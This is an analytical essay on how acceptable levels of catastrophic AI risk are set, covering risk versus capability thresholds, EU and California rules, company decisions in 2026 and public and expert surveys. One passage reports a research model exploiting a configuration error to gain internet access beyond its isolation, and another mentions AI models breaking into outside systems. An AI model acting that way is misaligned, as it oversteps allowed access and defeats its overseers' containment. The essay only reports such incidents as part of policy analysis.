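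*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave the first full account of how risk thresholds could work for the most capable AI systems. Such a threshold might limit the increase in the yearly chance of a major biological attack from releasing a model to a stated amount. AI companies were mostly using capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Developers prefer these because they can test what a model can do, whereas the risk also depends on who gets hold of it and what they want.

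Koessler and colleagues recommend using limits on risk to work out limits on a model's capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government will let a new model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. Ten groups try to make a weapon each year, and without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A model that doubled every group's chance would add 10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. So the developer could require safeguards for any model that at least doubles an attacker's chance. If the safeguards kept nine of the ten groups from using the model, the model could make the remaining group eleven times as likely to succeed before the added risk reached the limit.

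If a hundred groups are attempting an attack instead of ten, the same capability threshold allows ten times as much risk, and no test of the model would reveal this. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence about attackers while companies know what their models can do, so neither can estimate the risk well alone.

They would use risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not to determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. A company that has to meet a numerical limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, but one that sets no limit in advance can decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit.

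It is less clear where a regulator would get the limit. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries, but existing limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Someone who wants to justify a particular limit for AI can probably find an industry that uses it.

Since 2024 companies have gone from writing capability thresholds to building models that reach them. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has to apply stronger safeguards at this level. But the threshold only describes what a model can do, and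 doesn't specify how likely a disastrous attack may be, or how many people it might harm, before OpenAI would have to stop.

### What the law leaves to the companies

In July 2025 the European Union released a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must define measurable tiers for each of these risks, mainly in terms of what its models can do. It must also explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and it may not go ahead with a model that fails the company's own criteria. It may also use probability estimates, but the code doesn't require them.

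Under the code, the company proposes the acceptable level of risk and the European Commission's AI Office can challenge it. This is more than self-regulation, because the Act gives the Commission power to evaluate models, demand changes and fine companies. But neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Two companies could therefore choose different limits and the AI Office could find both reasonable, whereas British nuclear operators all faced the same published limits.

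California's law on frontier AI, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining their risk thresholds, but again lets them choose those thresholds. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the forecasts concern far larger disasters.

OpenAI covers both sets of rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI described its older, voluntary rules as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The April 2025 version of those rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, rules out releasing a model with "High" capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For "Critical" capabilities, the same applies during development. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards,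 top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The company's risk appetite therefore depends on what "sufficiently" means, which people inside the company decide. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The American federal government has so far asked for less than Europe. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation the official response to a series of alarming safety failures. Outside evaluators can tell a company that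 it has misjudged a danger, but under this arrangement the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

### Two decisions in November 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) than it had at the time. Amodei adds that no incident prompted the decision, and calls a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

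The delay is costly, which is some evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously. But Amodei justifies it by a standard of security and alignment, and doesn't give a probability of catastrophe that the company would accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

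Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will make AI turn out well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible. Lifland clearly expects the technical problem to take longer than Amodei does. They may also disagree about how small a "very small" risk has to be, but nobody can tell without a number.

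On 18 November, OpenAI described its own decisions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI fixed the error and resumed, though it didn't claim that a model could never break out of its isolated systems. Somebody at OpenAI must have judged the remaining chance of an escape low enough to resume.

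OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported. OpenAI set the bar, tested the model and decided how to respond to the result. The collider physicists were in much the same position, but they had no competitors about to switch on a rival machine.

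There are good reasons for companies to run the controls on their own models. Their engineers know the models best, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which no legislature could do. But a legislature could still decide how much risk those controls may leave. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it aspires to have safety cases for its models, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. It admits how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Even with a perfect safety case, someone would still have to decide what counts as safe enough.

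Both companies want new laws. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities. Amodei proposes a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of progress. Laws like these would make it much easier for outsiders to check a company's judgement, but the company would still decide how much risk was acceptable unless legislators specified that too.

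### What 933 Australians would accept

Researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians for their 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay. Noetel doesn't name a funder in the article or explain how the team recruited respondents or defined catastrophe for them.

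A major advantage of the question as a measure of risk appetite is that it gives everyone the same probabilities, so people who think AI is harmless and people who think it is deadly judge the same trade. But it leaves out the deaths that advanced AI might prevent if it arrived sooner. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI halved the death rate as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would mean around 300 million more deaths. Cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points would save 360 million lives on average if a catastrophe killed everyone, but only 36 million if it killed a tenth of humanity. Someone who simply counted lives could therefore answer either way, depending on how many people she thought a catastrophe would kill.

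Another question did include benefits, and half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. This is very cautious. A person with 40 years left who wanted only to maximise her expected years of life would accept a risk of up to one in three for 20 more. If she squared the chance of success, like the cautious legislator in the earlier example, she would still accept about 18%. People who refuse 1% probably think the end of humanity is much worse than their own death, or don't believe that anyone could deliver the benefits. A legislature should respect the first reason as a value judgement, but the second is a factual belief that evidence might change.

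### Checking the comparison with aviation

In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel writes that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher than that, or 30,000 times higher according to AI experts, and compares it to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

The 4,000 can't be derived from the article's 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and its forecasts of a 2% to 12% risk of AI catastrophe by 2100. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, and compares the risk over the rest of the century with the risk of a single flight. The article's figure of about 150 deaths a year from flying is a much better starting point. The forecasts appear to be the median answers of superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which counted the death of a tenth of humanity as a catastrophe. The table adds the same groups' estimates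 of extinction risk, and assumes that the population is 8 billion and that any lesser catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of it.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a lesser AI catastrophe | 1.62% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 43 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths a year, over 75 years | 580,000 | 4.2 million |
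| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths a year | about 3,900 | about 28,000 |

Both multiples round to Noetel's figures. At five planes a day, 580,000 deaths a year is about 320 per plane, roughly a full Dreamliner. If Noetel calculated the figures this way, the units are consistent, since both sides of the comparison are deaths per year worldwide.

The comparison is still weak evidence of what Australians want. About 70% of the expected deaths in the superforecasters' column come from the 0.38% chance of extinction, the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can make reliably. The calculation also spreads the risk evenly over 75 years, though Noetel calls it the risk that Australians "currently face". The gap also depends on how much people fly. If they flew twice as often at the same risk per flight, it would shrink to 2,000 without AI becoming any safer.

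The same forecasts, stated as a risk to one person, give the average human about a 1 in 14,000 chance of dying from AI each year, which is the risk of taking six flights a day. Some people who would never tolerate five crashes a day might tolerate that individual risk. The 94% chose neither version, so "as safe as flying" shows that people want AI to be very safe but doesn't give a regulator a limit.

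### What national security professionals would accept

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed a more specialised group that included former under secretaries in the US government and retired generals or admirals. The Forecasting Research Institute was a partner in the 70-question survey, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, helped fund it. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the think tank's announcement, doesn't give the total number of respondents, but 42 people completed the cybersecurity questions.

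The survey described a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people, about an eightieth of the tournament's minimum. Of the respondents, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause one by 2050, and 61% put the probability at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% gave a probability below 5% and still considered it at or over their limit. So a fair number of people who spent their careers on national security have a limit under 5%, even with American leadership at stake. This is informative because one would expect them to accept more risk to stay ahead of China.

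The 61% is harder to use by itself, because each person compared their own estimate with their own limit. Two respondents could give the same answer because one has a high estimate and the other a low limit, and better evidence would reassure only the first. The figure also includes people whose estimate exactly equals their limit. It doesn't show what respondents want done, since someone who thinks the risk is too high might want a treaty, stricter testing or a pause.

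The respondents answered before a run of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, is sure the incidents would have influenced the results. The incidents might have raised people's estimates of the risk, but there is no obvious reason for them to change how much risk people will accept.

### Scientific consensus and public support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that would give both scientists and the public a say in whether developers can build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI,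 and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

The two conditions resemble the division of labour in which experts estimate the risk and citizens decide whether to take it, except that either group can veto development. The statement also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build. Experts disagree so widely about AI that the first condition would probably keep the ban in place for many years.

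The conditions overlap, because "safely" already includes a judgement about how much risk to accept. If nearly all scientists agreed that superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing everyone, some people would still call that safe enough and others would call it monstrous. The statement also doesn't specify who decides when a consensus is broad or support is strong, though a short statement that people from left and right could sign was unlikely to.

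### Polls without deliberation

Any government that relied on public support would have to measure it, and so far the main evidence comes from surveys. Respondents answer in a minute or two, without the month of study that helped South Korea's undecided participants choose a side. Answers about extinction risk also depend heavily on the question's format, so Australians might well respond differently if a fall in risk were expressed as "1 in 20" to "1 in 200".

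This is a strong objection to reading a precise limit off a survey, but a weaker one to the general direction of the results, because support of 80% could fall a long way before it became a minority. An assembly like the one in Britain could address the objection by putting the same trade-off to people who have heard the case for and against it. They should hear about the downsides of a delay and that some experts doubt it would make anyone safer.

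### Rivalry between states

Many people who would like AI to develop more slowly think it would be too risky for a country to slow down alone. Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, the United States couldn't give Australians the ten-year delay they were asked about, however many wanted it. Lifland agrees that the American lead is much too short, but would pause and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland would resume development only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

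If a rival is also developing AI, a government can't eliminate the risk by stopping its own companies. Suppose it thinks their AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's would have an 8% chance. If it stops them, the risk is 8% multiplied by the chance that the rival continues, so stopping is safer as long as that chance is below 62.5%. A government that is sure its rival won't stop can therefore accept a 5% risk that it would otherwise reject, even though its risk appetite hasn't changed.

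But the rival can reason in the same way. Each side then runs a risk that neither would accept alone, and the race may make both programmes more dangerous than they would otherwise be. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger among companies. If each company may count only the risk it adds to what its competitors are doing anyway, all of them can behave recklessly while claiming to have added very little. The argument from rivalry is therefore a good reason to doubt the value of stopping alone, but also to seek an agreement, since stopping is more worthwhile when the rival is likely to stop too.

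### Nobody with authority over the whole risk

An agreement would still need somebody to set the limit and divide it up. If the world accepted a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and expected 200 large training projects, all equally dangerous, each could carry a risk of about 1 in 20,000. With 2,000 projects, each could carry only about 1 in 200,000. Neither a company nor a country can work out its own share without knowing what all the others plan to do.

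Dutch officials can divide a national limit among chemical plants because all the plants are in the Netherlands. Nobody has that power over AI worldwide. The European Union can regulate companies that sell there, and California can regulate companies that operate there, but neither can bind a laboratory run by the Chinese or American government. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. A treaty between those two countries would cover most of the leading developers, but it would exclude other countries, whose people also bear the risk.

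Cooperation is much more modest for now. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each government would learn about some of the other's accidents, though the hotline itself wouldn't limit risk. Negotiators would need that kind of information before they could agree on a number for acceptable risk.
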